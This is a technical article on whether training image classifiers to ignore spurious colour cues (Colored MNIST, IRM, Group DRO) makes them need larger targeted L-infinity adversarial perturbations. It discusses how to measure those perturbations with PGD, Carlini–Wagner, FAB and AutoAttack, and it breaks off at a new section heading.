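# Does ignoring a spurious feature make a classifier resist adversarial attacks? Colour shortcuts and targeted L-infinity perturbations

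## Colour shortcuts, adversarial examples and the question that joins them

An image classifier learns to label pictures from examples that people have already labelled. When colour goes with the label in those examples, the classifier can learn to rely on colour, and it then fails on pictures where colour no longer matches the label. Debiasing methods are training procedures meant to prevent this. An attacker can also change the label a classifier assigns, sometimes to one the attacker chose, by altering a picture so slightly that a person would not care. The question that joins the two problems is whether a classifier trained to ignore colour also needs a larger alteration, measured as the largest change to any pixel, before it confidently assigns the attacker's chosen label.

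The evidence so far does not show that ignoring colour reliably makes a classifier resist adversarial attacks. An attacker can no longer exploit colour but can still alter the rest of the image. The perturbation needed for a successful attack can grow, stay the same or shrink, depending on what the classifier relies on instead. Training directly on attacked images has increased the required perturbation much more reliably. Few experiments have measured exactly how ignoring colour affects the size of this perturbation, so part of the answer rests on theory and related results.

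### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes how a classifier trained on images of cows mostly on green pasture and camels mostly in desert can misclassify a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is the core feature because it determines the true label. The landscape is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A 2024 survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which arises only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

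In photographs the two kinds of feature are hard to pull apart, so much of the research uses a synthetic dataset called Colored MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label from its digit: 0 for the digits 0–4, and 1 for the digits 5–9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
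3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment, meaning a batch of data gathered under one set of conditions. The swap rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The best shape-only classifier scores 75% because step 2 flips each preliminary label with probability 25%, and a digit's shape doesn't show whether its label was flipped. Colour predicts the label better in training because step 3 bases colour on the label after the flip. A classifier that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% overall. At test the correlation reverses, and the same classifier is right 10% of the time.

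| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-only rule (by arithmetic) | 85% | 10% |
| Best shape-only rule (by arithmetic) | 75% | 75% |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale copies | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The last three rows are results from Arjovsky and colleagues. The ordinarily trained classifier scored above the colour-only ceiling on its training images, presumably by memorising some of them, and its 17.1% accuracy at test means that it also used shape a little. IRM, a debiasing method, scored about eight points below the shape-only ceiling at test.

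The label noise also limits confidence, which affects attacks that must reach a confidence threshold. A well-calibrated shape-only classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 75% on every image. A calibrated classifier that uses both cues gives about 94% when colour and shape agree, as they do in roughly two thirds of the training images, and about 65% when they conflict. If an attack must reach 90%, it might well need a larger perturbation against the shape-only classifier because that classifier never reaches 90% on any natural image, even if it is no better at resisting attacks.

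With only two classes, a targeted attack also has only one wrong label to aim at, a limitation that multi-class variants avoid. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) gives each of the ten digits its own mean colour and draws each training image's colour from a normal distribution around that mean. For test images, it picks among the ten means at random. A smaller variance makes the bias stronger. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (2023) describes the Biased-MNIST dataset as colouring the background instead of the digit, so the spurious feature covers most of the pixels.

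Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, used a ten-class version to measure how strongly the bias affects a network. They call an image bias-aligned when a rule based on colour would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting when it would not. With 99% of the training images aligned, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 50.3% on test images whose colour had no relation to the digit, compared with 96.4% after the same training on unbiased data. When they made colour the thing to predict and digit shape the spurious feature, the shape did no harm, and accuracy stayed at 99.97%. They argue that a network learns a spurious feature when it is easier to learn than the core one. The training curves fit this explanation, because loss on aligned images fell almost to zero before loss on conflicting images began to fall.

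### How debiasing methods work

One family of methods penalises a classifier for behaving differently across environments. IRM looks for an internal representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. In practice, it adds a penalty, λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1, to each environment's training loss and sums the results. Here Rᵉ is the loss in environment e, Φ is the network's output and w is a dummy scaling factor. The penalty is positive whenever rescaling the output would lower the loss in some environment. A network that relies on colour incurs this penalty because colour is 80% reliable in one environment and 90% in the other, so the two environments warrant different levels of confidence.

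V-REx, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020), penalises the variance of the losses across the two training environments. A colour-based rule has a different loss in each, so a heavy penalty pushes the network towards shape, even if that raises the loss in the environment where colour worked best.

Domain-adversarial methods act on the features inside the network. Ganin and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second classifier that tries to tell which environment an image came from, and reverse its gradient on the way back, so that the features become useless for that task. The conditional version, CDANN, uses one such environment classifier for each class label plus a further one for all classes together, according to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*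 (2023). (The word "adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two parts of the network. Nobody perturbs any pixels.)

Group DRO (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*) divides the training data into groups by label and spurious feature, for instance red digits with label 0, and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. It works only with strong regularisation, because a network that fits every training image perfectly has no worst group left to improve. On celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, Group DRO and ordinary training both scored 41.1% on the worst group under default settings. With a strong penalty on the weights, Group DRO scored 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%.

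*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes RandConv, which randomises colour and texture directly. RandConv passes training images through a convolution filter with new random weights each time, which keeps large shapes but scrambles details smaller than the filter. It also penalises the network for giving different outputs to differently scrambled copies of the same image. A filter one pixel wide randomly recolours the image. Applying such filters to only a tenth of the training data raised average accuracy on four unfamiliar digit collections from 53.5% to 69.2%.

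All of these methods can succeed without erasing colour from the network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that ordinarily trained networks usually learn the core features well but give the spurious ones too much weight in the last layer. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on data in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the last layer on a small balanced dataset, so the earlier layers still compute the background or the colour. This is relevant to adversarial attacks because an attacker changes the input and can benefit from any path through the network.

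*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reimplemented five correction methods, including Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and tested them with scarce data and very strong spurious correlations. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally did better than those two. Many methods needed group labels that practitioners rarely have, and the validation sets held too few images that broke the correlation for tuning to be reliable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that deep feature reweighting also degrades substantially on Colored MNIST when the make-up of the groups themselves changes at test time.

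Tuning has long been a problem on this dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, chose each method's settings by its accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. Ordinary training, IRM, a DRO method and conditional domain-adversarial training then all scored between 10.0% and 10.4% on the reversed test environment, about the same as a rule that uses only colour. Choosing settings this way rewards the use of colour, so these scores are unsurprising. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, found the same conflict: ordinary training beat IRM on every domain available for validation but did worse on the wider set of domains that mattered.

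IRM can also fail in ways that better tuning would not fix. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests it on a three-colour version in which colour reveals the environment and the environment reveals the label. IRM's accuracy fell sharply once these links were stronger than the link between shape and label. *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (Dranker, He and Belinkov, 2021) reports that, in language tasks, IRM solved a toy problem perfectly but gained only a few points on real sentences. On sentences with a planted cue that always pointed to a wrong label, IRM scored 83.5%, against 79.2% for ordinary training and 88.9% for a model trained without the cue.

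So a network may still depend on colour after debiasing. An experiment that attacks such a network must also report the network's accuracy on conflicting images, because otherwise a null result could mean that the debiasing failed.

### Adversarial examples and the pixel budget

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" for an image with an imperceptible, deliberately computed change that alters a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the term in much the same way, for a natural-looking input that is made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one and causes the model to give a wrong output.

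The L-infinity size of a perturbation δ is the largest change it makes to any pixel value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The L-infinity budget ε caps this size. Each colour channel of each pixel has its own value between 0 and 1, so one step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a budget of 0.007 on photographs and 0.25 on MNIST. They justified the larger budget by noting that MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white, so people can still read the altered digits. At 0.25, a one-step attack made one type of neural network misclassify 89.4% of test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their explanation depends on the fact that the budget limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change. If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, shifting every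 pixel by ε in the worst direction moves the score by εmn, so many negligible changes can add up to a large one.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, and a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. The original formulation was targeted. As *Demystifying Deep Neural Networks Through Interpretation* (2020) recounts it, the attacker picks a label and minimises a loss that balances reaching that label against staying close to the original image. Adding a required confidence p gives the quantity at issue here, the minimum targeted perturbation:

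ε*(x, t, p) = the smallest ‖δ‖∞ for which x + δ is a valid image and the classifier gives label t a probability of at least p.

When p is above one half, a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so ε* is never smaller than the untargeted minimum. It can be much larger, and it can vary between targets. Untargeted tests would therefore miss one possible effect. In a ten-colour dataset, pushing an image towards the colour of class t might be a way to reach t with a small perturbation on a biased network, but no help on a debiased one.

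### Neither requirement contains the other

A colour-invariant classifier gives the same output for an image and its recoloured copy. Turning a bright red stroke green takes the red channel from 1 to 0 and the green channel from 0 to 1, a change with an L-infinity size of 1, the largest possible. It is also a single change, known in advance and uniform across the digit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines adversarial robustness as withstanding every perturbation in an allowed set around each image. With an L-infinity budget of 0.25, the full recolouring lies far outside this set, and almost none of the perturbations inside it are recolourings.

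Perfect colour invariance is easy to build, but it need not make a classifier more robust. Suppose a filter keeps only the larger of the red and green values at each pixel and passes the resulting grey image to a greyscale classifier. Red and green copies of a digit then produce identical outputs. An attacker can still make any change to the grey image within the budget by changing the digit's own colour channel by the same amount, so the combined classifier is exactly as robust as the greyscale one inside it. Two networks could therefore be equally invariant to colour behind this filter and still differ greatly in robustness. The 89.4% error rate above came from a network trained on plain MNIST, which has no colour to rely on. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on attacked images, its error against the same one-step attack fell to 17.9%.

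A classifier can also be robust without being invariant. For example, a rule could compare the brightest red value in the image with the brightest green value and answer 1 if the red value is higher. If the digit has at least one fully bright stroke pixel, the higher value is 1 and the other is 0. An attacker with budget ε can bring them to 1 − ε and ε at most, so the answer stays the same for every budget below 0.5. The rule depends only on colour and is wrong on 90% of the reversed test images. But on images like those in training, it keeps 85% accuracy under attack, ten percentage points more than any shape-only classifier could reach without an attack. Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a simple rule, and a network that sums weak colour evidence over hundreds of pixels would be far easier to attack. Still, the example rules out the general claim that relying on a spurious feature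 makes a classifier vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Real debiasing methods also guarantee less than the perfect filter does. IRM and V-REx constrain losses averaged over training images, in which every digit is wholly red or wholly green. They do not directly limit the output for a digit speckled with faint red and green, which an attacker can create. RandConv covers many more colourings but samples them at random, and training on random variation can protect poorly against the worst case. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random pixel noise at the full budget of 0.25. The attack still succeeded on 86.2% or 90.4% of images, depending on the type of noise.

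Krueger and colleagues describe both requirements as minimising the worst loss over a set of possible changes to the data, with a different set for each. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, go further and list invisible perturbations and unfamiliar backgrounds as symptoms of one problem, which is that networks follow rules that work on familiar data and fail elsewhere. The shortcuts they mention include high-frequency patterns that people can barely see. If they are right, colour is one shortcut among many, and a method aimed at colour leaves the others in place.

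## Measuring the smallest perturbation that forces a chosen label

A debiased classifier resists attack better if its minimum targeted perturbation, ε*(x, t, p), is larger. Computing this number exactly is infeasible for large networks, so experimenters estimate it by attacking the network. The estimate depends on the attack, the target label and the size of the network's raw scores, and any of these can make one classifier look more robust than another when it isn't.

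### The definition and its two bounds

Write x₁, …, x_d for the pixel values of image x, counting each colour channel separately. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written z₁, …, z_K. It then turns the logits into probabilities by the softmax formula, P_t = exp(z_t) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). In these terms:

ε*(x, t, p) = the minimum of maxᵢ |δᵢ| over all δ for which P_t(x + δ) ≥ p and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

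Because pixel values are limited, an attacker cannot darken a black pixel or brighten a fully bright one, and a budget of 1 is enough to turn x into any other valid image. So ε* is at most 1 if some valid image gets label t with probability at least p, and infinite otherwise. Raising p never lowers ε*, because a perturbation that reaches the higher confidence also reaches the lower one.

The confidence condition is equivalent to the logit inequality z_t − ln Σ_{j≠t} exp(zⱼ) ≥ ln(p/(1−p)). The right-hand side is 0 at p = 0.5, about 2.2 at p = 0.9 and about 4.6 at p = 0.99.

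Stored images allow only 256 values per channel. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) search for the smallest perturbation using continuous values, then round the result. If rounding spoils the attack, they adjust one pixel value at a time until it works again. Rounding matters for ImageNet photographs because they could force any label they chose by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value. On MNIST, their perturbations averaged about 40 steps of 1/255, so rounding makes little difference.

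The size of a successful attack's perturbation is an upper bound on ε*, since a smaller one may exist, but a failed attack gives no bound. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within some budget can succeed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers, and that the exact solvers available for some networks need too much computation to run on large ones. *NERO-Net* (2026) still describes attacks as the standard way to evaluate robustness, for the same reason.

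The lower bound from a certificate and the upper bound from attacks can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST network trained to be certifiable. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, its certificate guaranteed an adversarial accuracy (the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack) of at least 93.32%. The attacks reduced it to 93.96%, leaving 0.64% of the images undecided. Certificates are rarely this tight for ordinarily trained networks.

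An attack gives only an upper bound on ε*, so if the debiased classifier has the larger measured ε*, the attack may simply have worked less well on it. Proving that the debiased classifier is more robust would require a lower bound on its ε* that exceeds the upper bound for the biased baseline. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that further searching can only lower a measured robustness curve. Its method rejects a new defence if that defence's curve after a low-compute attack is below an established defence's curve after a high-compute one. The new defence would then also rank lower under the high-compute attack, although a still stronger attack might lower the established defence's curve too.

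### Targeted PGD and a search over budgets

The most direct way to estimate ε* is to test whether an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), can reach the target label at each of a series of budgets. The measurement runs as follows.

1. Choose a target label t, a confidence p and a budget ε. Start from x or from a random point within ε of it.
2. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss −ln P_t. Then clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. As a formula, the new image is clip(x′ − α · sign(∇(−ln P_t(x′)))), where x′ is the current image.
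3. Repeat step 2 and check after every move whether P_t has reached p.
4. If it has not, try again from other random starting points.
5. Lower ε after a success and raise it after a failure, until the gap between the largest failing budget and the smallest successful one is small enough.

The attack that Mądry and colleagues describe is untargeted: it raises the loss on the true label and leaves the wrong label open.

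Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) give a concrete schedule for step 5 in *AttackBench*. They start at 1/255, double the budget after each failure or halve it after each success until they have bracketed ε*, and then bisect, for ten runs in all. If ε* is 0.1, or about 25/255, doubling takes six runs, ending with a failure at 16/255 and a success at 32/255, and the other four narrow the gap to 1/255. Their cap of 2,000 passes through the network leaves about 100 gradient steps per run.

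Bisection assumes that success at one budget implies success at every larger one. A perturbation that fits within one budget also fits within any larger one, but PGD can still fail at the larger budget, where its starting points and often its step size are different. Experimenters should therefore keep the smallest successful perturbation from any run. They should also check every step within a run because, as Cinà and colleagues point out, many implementations return only the last image.

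Random restarts guard against getting stuck. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the end points lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture held up fairly well for their own networks. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's later set of four attacks, lowered the reported adversarial accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST, and from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a larger drop for other networks, from 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack to 42.43% under AutoAttack, with the same training method and budget.

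The choice of target also affects how large the perturbation must be. Carlini and Wagner either picked a wrong label at random, or attacked every wrong label and kept the easiest or the hardest. The table gives the average L-infinity size of their perturbations.

| Target | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest wrong label | 0.13 | 0.0092 |
| Random wrong label | 0.16 | 0.013 |
| Hardest wrong label | 0.23 | 0.019 |

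The same network can look almost twice as robust under one convention as under another. The choice of target label also matters. In a ten-colour dataset, the colour of a conflicting image matches only one of the nine wrong labels. If colour makes that label easier to reach, averaging over random targets will mostly hide the effect, so an experimenter needs to attack that label separately.

### Attacks that search for the minimum directly

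Minimum-norm attacks shrink the perturbation as they go, which removes the need for a separate search over budgets. Carlini and Wagner minimise the size of the perturbation plus c · f, where c is a constant and

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The term f falls as the target's logit rises relative to the others, and stops falling once its lead reaches κ, the confidence parameter. For L-infinity, penalising the largest change directly worked badly because only one pixel at a time incurs a penalty, so the search oscillates between pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. They start τ at 1 and cut it by a tenth each time the search brings every change below it, stopping when the search fails to do so.

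They also compared seven versions of f, using Euclidean distance on MNIST. One version directly optimised the target's probability towards one half. Against the hardest targets it succeeded on at most 35% of images, while the logit gap above succeeded on all of them. The target's probability is close to zero around the original image, and its gradient there is tiny. An experimenter who needs the target's probability to reach p should therefore optimise logits and use the probability only to check for success.

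The confidence parameter κ differs from p because it sets a minimum lead in logits rather than a probability. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) states that the target's logit must exceed every other logit by at least κ. With two classes, this means a probability of at least 1/(1 + exp(−κ)). *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), which attacks a detector of malicious network traffic, uses a lead of 0.2, equivalent to 55% confidence. With ten classes, nine other labels share the remaining probability, so a lead of 4.6, which gives 99% confidence with two classes, guarantees only about 92%. To guarantee p among K classes, κ must be ln((K−1)p/(1−p)), or about 6.8 for 99% and ten classes.

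The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein's paper on minimally distorted examples, treats the classifier as linear near the current image. Under this approximation, the L-infinity distance to the boundary between the true label y and another label l is |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. FAB moves to the nearest such boundary within the pixel limits, biasing each step towards the original image. Whenever it reaches a misclassified image, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues. A single run gives the adversarial accuracy at every perturbation budget.

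Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five L-infinity budgets, FAB was slightly stronger on average than PGD with as many restarts, reducing adversarial accuracy to 45.47% compared with 46.07%. But in its worst case, FAB left accuracy 17.1 percentage points higher than the strongest attack did, while PGD's largest gap was 10.7 points. On larger photographs, PGD was slightly stronger on average.

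FAB stops at the boundary, where the true label and a wrong one are tied, so it does not measure ε* for a high p. Its targeted version uses the target only to choose a direction and counts any wrong label as a success. With two classes, adding ln(p/(1−p)) to the true label's logit before running the attack fixes this by moving the tie to where the target's probability is p.

### AutoAttack and the recent benchmarks

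AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD, a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best image so far, with the ordinary untargeted loss
- APGD with a targeted loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores
- FAB, aimed at the same nine labels
- Square Attack, which tries random changes, keeps those that help and uses no gradients

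Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published defences with no random component. For 48 of them, adversarial accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

AutoAttack includes targeted attacks but measures untargeted robustness, because any wrong label counts. Its targeted loss is −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2), where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th largest logit. This requires at least four classes, and the standard Colored MNIST task has two. Even with ten classes, the loss is designed to change the label, not to reach a given confidence. The plain logit gap is a better loss for reaching a chosen label at a confidence threshold.

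Any test on digits should include Square Attack. It was the strongest of the four attacks, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein examined, though it was usually the weakest on photographs.

Benchmarks since 2024 estimate how close each attack comes to the true minimum. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of common attacks. For each network, they took the smallest perturbation that any attack had found for each image and used these to plot adversarial accuracy against perturbation budget. They then scored each attack by how closely its own curve matched this combined curve, with 100% for a perfect match. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the two APGD variants with the doubling-and-bisection search scored 97.6% and 97.5%, the best dedicated minimum-norm attack scored 90.8%, and the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack scored 62.5%. On ImageNet, the leading attacks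 were within about two points of each other. A good fixed-budget attack with a search over budgets is therefore a sensible default.

They also found large differences between versions of the same attack. On ImageNet, APGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its creators' own code, and the two used different default losses. A study that reports only that it used APGD therefore omits important details, including the implementation and the loss.

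Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD, and tested the combination on 13 defended networks that they had not used to build it. Under L-infinity, the largest combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the full range of perturbation budgets on 10 of the 13. At the single budget that leaderboards normally use, it did so on only 5, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The combination is therefore hardly stronger than AutoAttack here, but it gives results for the full range of budgets, and the choice of budget can change how networks rank. When they varied the budget, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking.

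Neither benchmark requires a chosen label or a minimum confidence. Cinà and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, and Scionis and colleagues counted any misclassification as a success, even in their targeted runs. It is still unknown which attack comes closest to ε* at, say, p = 0.99.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction even though small adversarial perturbations exist. The measured ε* is then too large, so the network looks more robust than it is.

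Very large logits can cause this. The untargeted loss −ln P_y has the gradient −(1 − P_y)∇z_y + Σ_{j≠y} Pⱼ∇zⱼ. When the network is almost certain of the true label, P_y is close to 1 and every other Pⱼ is close to 0, so the whole expression shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect with FAB and PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Adversarial accuracy |
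|---|---|
| PGD, original logits | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | 12.9% |
| The same, with a larger step size | 2.5% |
| FAB, original logits | 0.3% |

Dividing the logits by a constant does not change the predicted labels. The network had almost no robustness at this budget, and PGD had failed to reveal this because of the scale of the logits.

A targeted attack largely avoids this problem. The gradient of its loss, −ln P_t, is −(1 − P_t)∇z_t + Σ_{j≠t} Pⱼ∇zⱼ. At the start P_t is near 0 and P_y near 1, so the gradient is roughly ∇z_y − ∇z_t, which does not vanish. It fades only when the target's probability approaches 1, and by then the attack has succeeded. The older remedy, according to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), was Carlini and Wagner's logit-based objective, which made their attack effective against defensive distillation. That defence trains a network on another network's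 softened probabilities.

Logit scale could easily distort an untargeted comparison of debiasing methods. Group DRO, for example, needs a strong penalty on the weights, which tends to keep logits small. A baseline trained normally, without that penalty, may have much larger logits. PGD with the untargeted loss could then overstate the baseline's robustness and hide a benefit of debiasing.

Other networks mask gradients through their design. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. Such a network kept its clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB, but fell to 20.44% under Square Attack and 18.50% under the full AutoAttack. Cinà and colleagues tested the same defence and gave FAB an optimality score below 1%, against 95.8% for the best version of APGD. In their test, FAB fooled the network on more than 97% of images,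 but with perturbations far larger than necessary. So a high success rate with no limit on perturbation size doesn't show that an estimate of ε* is accurate.

Several checks can expose masking:

- Set the budget to 1. If some test image already gets label t with probability p, the attacker could turn x into that image, so an attack that still fails is not working properly.
- Run a gradient-free attack. If Square Attack finds a smaller perturbation than PGD, the gradient-based search was too weak.
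- Divide the logits by a constant, and vary the step size and the loss. At p = 0.5 in a two-class task, ε* depends only on the predicted labels, so rescaling should leave the estimate unchanged.
- Count the zero entries in the gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that nearly all entries were zero until they rescaled the logits.
- Try perturbations from one classifier on the other. If one that worked on the biased baseline also fools the debiased classifier, and is smaller than anything the direct attack found, the direct attack has overestimated ε*.

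The combined attack of Scionis and colleagues uses only gradient-based methods, and they acknowledge that it does not evaluate gradient-hiding defences faithfully.

### How logit scale enters the result

For a linear classifier with two classes, we can compute ε* exactly. Let y be the true label and t the other one, and let the difference between their logits be z_t − z_y = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. On a correctly classified image this difference is negative, and its size is the margin, m = z_y − z_t.

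With two classes, P_t is at least p exactly when z_t − z_y ≥ ln(p/(1−p)). The attacker therefore has to raise the difference by m + ln(p/(1−p)). The most that a budget of ε can achieve is ε‖w‖₁, by moving each pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Setting the two equal gives

ε* = (m + ln(p/(1−p))) / ‖w‖₁.

At p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, and this reduces to the distance formula that FAB uses. The derivation ignores the limits on pixel values, and including them can only make ε* larger. In an image of pure black and white pixels, each value can move in only one direction, so the sum in ‖w‖₁ should include only the weights of pixels that can move towards the chosen label. If those weights account for half of ‖w‖₁, ε* doubles.

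Model A has m = 4 and ‖w‖₁ = 40. Model B doubles all of A's weights and the constant b, so it has m = 8 and ‖w‖₁ = 80. The two models have the same boundary and agree on the label of every image.

| Target confidence p | ln(p/(1−p)) | ε* for model A | ε* for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.127 | 0.114 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.155 | 0.127 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.215 | 0.157 |

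When the attack must reach 99% confidence, model A seems to need a perturbation over a third larger than the other model does, although an attacker can change either model's label equally easily. The perturbation needed to reach a high confidence threshold depends on both the distance to the decision boundary and how steeply confidence rises beyond it. Longer training, weaker weight penalties or a different loss can change that steepness.

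Calibration removes this particular difference. A calibrated classifier is right on about 75% of the predictions it makes with 75% confidence. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out images, which would turn A and B into the same model.

Calibration is not enough on Colored MNIST, because the flipped labels limit a calibrated shape-only classifier to 75% confidence, a margin of ln 3, or 1.10. To reach 90% confidence in the wrong label, an attacker has to raise the logit difference by 1.10 + 2.20 = 3.30, three times what it takes to change the label. A calibrated classifier that uses both shape and colour has about 94% confidence when the two agree, a margin of 2.83. The attacker then has to raise the logit difference by 5.03, only 1.8 times what it takes to change the label. If the linear formula held and both classifiers had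 the same ε* at p = 0.5, the shape-only one would appear about 1.7 times as robust at p = 0.9, only because the labels are noisy.

With two classes, there is only one wrong label, so a targeted attack at p = 0.5 is the same as an untargeted attack. Above p = 0.5, the two differ only in the confidence they require. Testing whether colour makes one wrong label easier for an attacker to reach than another requires a version with more classes, preferably without flipped labels.

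### What a fair comparison has to report

A comparison of a debiased classifier with a biased baseline should plot ε* against the threshold p, starting at 0.5. If the debiased classifier needs a larger perturbation at every p, the finding does not depend on one threshold. If there is no gap at 0.5 but one appears and grows with p, differences in confidence are the more likely explanation. The logits should be calibrated first, and the report should say on which images, because a classifier that relies on colour may be well calibrated when colour matches the label and badly overconfident when it doesn't.

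Results for aligned and conflicting images should be reported separately. A biased classifier may have a large margin on aligned images, where colour supports the true label, and a small one on conflicting images. An average over both would then depend mostly on how many of each the test set contains.

The measurement should include only images that the classifiers label correctly before the attack. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right on 80% of images, the easiest-target attack needs no change on the other 20%. On the reversed Colored MNIST test set, the ordinarily trained network was right only 17.1% of the time, so most values of ε* at p = 0.5 would be zero and the result would just reflect the network's accuracy. The cleanest choice is to use the images that both classifiers get right and report how many there are, since the few conflicting images that a biased baseline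 gets right may be unusual.

Averaging only over successful attacks can be badly misleading. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison of objectives on MNIST, one objective reached the hardest target on only 18% of images, with a mean Euclidean distance of 2.93, while the logit gap reached it on every image, with a mean of 6.03. The first objective looks twice as good by this measure because it succeeded only on the easy images. The median avoids this problem if we count each failure as larger than every success. When more than half of the attacks fail, the median has no finite value, and the report should give the largest budget tried and the failure rate.

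Finally, the comparison needs several networks of each kind, trained from different random seeds. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* averages its AutoAttack results over three seeds, and for one training method at a budget of 2/255, the adversarial accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points. Those networks were all trained to be robust. Debiased networks may vary more, since a method that removes the reliance on colour in one training run can fail to do so in the next. With only one network of each kind, a difference between them could be due to this variation rather than to debiasing.

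## The case that adversarial examples exploit spurious correlations

There is good reason to expect debiasing to make a classifier harder to attack, because reliance on colour shortcuts and vulnerability to adversarial examples may have the same cause. A network learns any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that don't determine it. If tiny pixel changes can reverse some of those patterns, an attacker can change the network's answer while the object still looks the same. A network that used only core features, such as a digit's shape, would not have this weakness, because people would notice a 3 being reshaped into an 8. On this view, colour and the patterns that attackers exploit are both spurious features, so training against spurious features should reduce both problems.

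### The causal account

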